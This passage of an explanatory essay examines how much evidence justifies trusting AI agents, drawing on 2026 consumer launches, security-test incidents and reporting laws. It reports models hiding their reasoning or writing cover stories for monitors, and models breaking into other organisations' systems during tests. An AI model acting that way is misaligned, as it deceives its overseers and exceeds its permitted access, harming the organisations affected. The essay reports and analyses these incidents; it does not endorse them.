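But an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). For such a model, 3,000 tests without a failure would be weaker evidence of how it behaves at work.

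### Agents with access to email and purchases

Consumers have granted agents access sooner than this arithmetic would justify. Meta launched Muse, an agent that can send emails, book travel and shop, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that by 21 October more than 10 million people had set one up, a quarter of them used it daily, and the average purchase was over $200. A user who had given Muse one job a day since the launch, and had seen every job succeed, could by then rule out only failure rates above about 7 per cent.

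Meta can learn much faster. If each of those 2.5 million daily users gave Muse one job a day, it would receive 3,000 jobs in under two minutes. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, 2,500 jobs would fail each day, though Meta would still need to find out which ones. Users can't inspect Meta's records.

The 10 million figure also overstates regular use. Curious people try a new product early, but changing habits takes longer. Just over 3 million people prompt Muse at least once a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, though that count may come from a slightly different date. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months and then apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

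Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, takes people's willingness to connect their email and calendars to Muse as a sign that they trust its security, according to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian news report. That willingness does show reliance, but people may also connect an account because the agent is of little use without it.

OpenAI widened access to Dots more gradually, starting with subscribers who paid $100 a month and reaching those who paid $20 on 2 December. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots can also send emails and shop, but users in the United States approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI has therefore given more people an agent while requiring their approval before it spends their money.

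Computing costs strongly influenced that timetable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Dots launched to a limited group because Dots needed a lot of computing power and because a small launch would show how people used them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). According to Forlini, OpenAI credits the wider release to efficiency, and its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. A company can limit an agent's release because of cost even when users trust the agent and it works well.

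Osmonbekov reports that Meta's finance chief expects "uneven" adoption among sellers that fear losing their direct relationship with customers. She expects more of them to join once agents have been shown to operate safely.

At work, people may rely on an agent before they have decided to trust it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) states that Dots are on by default for its enterprise customers. In the OpenAI departments that had been slower to adopt Codex, a company-wide effort made it the source of most AI output in about a month. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a week and sees no failures in a month can rule out only failure rates above 3 or 4 per cent. Staff's own experience therefore can't have justified so large a change so quickly, though they may have had good evidence from colleagues. Nobody has measured how many felt pressured to switch.

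### Do failures slow adoption?

Several serious failures became public in the second half of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), revealed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar incidents.

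Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a break-in that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The company found this fourth case in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. In all four cases, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. They also ran without the safeguards that released models have.

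The search found four cases in 481 million transcripts, but this is not a failure rate for customers' work, because in many of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. The search does show that a clean record depends heavily on how hard someone has looked. Anthropic did not discover what the early version of Opus 4.6 had done until months after it released the model.

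Anthropic blamed its own security, as well as its models' tendency toward motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Its *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) acknowledges that the company had described both tendencies in earlier documents about its models, so knowing about them had not prevented release. Anthropic tightened its security and planned an independent review with METR.

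Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic also introduced a system for business customers that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining their data. Customers gain privacy, but unretained data can't be searched later, and Anthropic found the January break-in by searching stored transcripts.

Set beside these failures, the year's main changes in deployment show little sign of a retreat:

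| 2026 | Failures and warnings | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins | |
| August | UK government testers report unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5; Meta's incident becomes public | Auto mode becomes the default for many Claude Code users; surveyed firms grow warier of unreviewed changes |
| September | Anthropic's fourth incident and Google's become public | Meta launches Muse and OpenAI launches Dots; agents open over 40 per cent of pull requests on GitHub |
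| October | | Muse passes 10 million set-ups |
| November | Lab staff doubt that their strongest models can be released safely | |
| December | | OpenAI opens Dots to $20 subscribers |

The exception is VentureBeat's survey of firms, in which support for unreviewed changes fell soon after the first disclosures. The disclosures may have contributed, but Plumb notes that the data can't establish a cause, and the two months' samples differed. The survey came before the September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, so the essay can't explain the fall.

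Adoption might have grown even faster without the incidents, but there is no comparison group to test this. Users also had some reason to keep using agents, because a break-in during a security test with safeguards off is little evidence of whether an agent will book the right flight. It is more relevant to a firm that lets agents work unattended with access to outside systems, where the tendencies Anthropic identified could also appear.

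The November warning was about models the public can't yet use. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted companies to stop training new models. These anonymous accounts aren't a survey of staff, so they can't show how common the view is.

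Under the delegation rule, this is mainly a limit of reliability and verification. The doubts come from the people who know the models best, so correcting a public misconception would not remove them. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. If companies do hold models back, they will accumulate unused capability. A competitor's release or a change of policy could then lead them to deploy it quickly, whether or not anyone had solved the safety problem.

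### Is slow adoption a safeguard?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however fast models improve, because people and institutions change slowly. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign them.

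The essay argues that safety also limits how fast AI is deployed in high-stakes work, often through regulation, and that it should. For example, a tool that the health-software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in old records but didn't help with new patients. A hospital that introduces such a tool slowly can discover the fault while few patients depend on the tool.

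Their later guide adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene after a company has built a model. This depends on deployment being slow enough for people to intervene. Muse gained access to millions of people's email and shopping in six weeks. Most of them had not yet reorganised their lives around it, but an agent can send the wrong message as soon as it has access to someone's email.

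*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that tests can mislead and that institutions adapt slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. The growth of coding agents gives this objection some support. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, a much faster pace than that of electrification. But automatic tests make work easier to check in software than in other fields, so agents may not spread as quickly in law or medicine. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the normal technology framework, except in the case of a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself.

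Caution also does harm. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), co-written by two of the main advocates of the slow-diffusion view, accepts that slowing change can gain time but criticises people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Its examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Such caution harms people who are injured by human drivers or can't afford a lawyer.

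Some forms of caution take more time than others. Suppose an agent fails on only one invoice job in 1,000, but the programmer can't yet know this. The job takes 120 minutes by hand, about 36 if she delegates it with the usual check, and 16 if she delegates it unchecked. Unlike refusing to delegate, delegating with the check gets her four-fifths of the possible time saving and builds the record that could later justify skipping the check. Slow adoption is a better safeguard when people spend the time testing agents on real work. This applies mostly to jobs where a check can catch the failure before it does harm.

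### What reporting and audit laws could add

Much of the evidence that could shorten the wait is in companies' private records, but three American states have begun to require some disclosure. From January 2027, New York will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The same article reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires safety frameworks, gives developers 15 days to report incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

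Reports could reveal serious failures that companies would otherwise keep quiet, and whistleblower protections could let worried staff raise specific problems with officials instead of speaking anonymously to journalists. But a reporting deadline helps only after a company notices an incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the one from January. California's law also defines critical incidents narrowly, mainly as those involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so a wrong invoice would not count and the four Claude break-ins might not either.

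Audits could be more useful for judging everyday reliability, because auditors can examine records that users never see. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework wouldn't answer the programmer's question, and neither would incident reports, which include failures but not successes. To estimate a failure rate, she would need counts of both for each model and kind of job, with someone independent checking a random sample of the work. By the 3/*n* rule, every shop with similar invoices could learn from a clean sample of about 3,000 invoice jobs what would take her nearly three years to learn alone.
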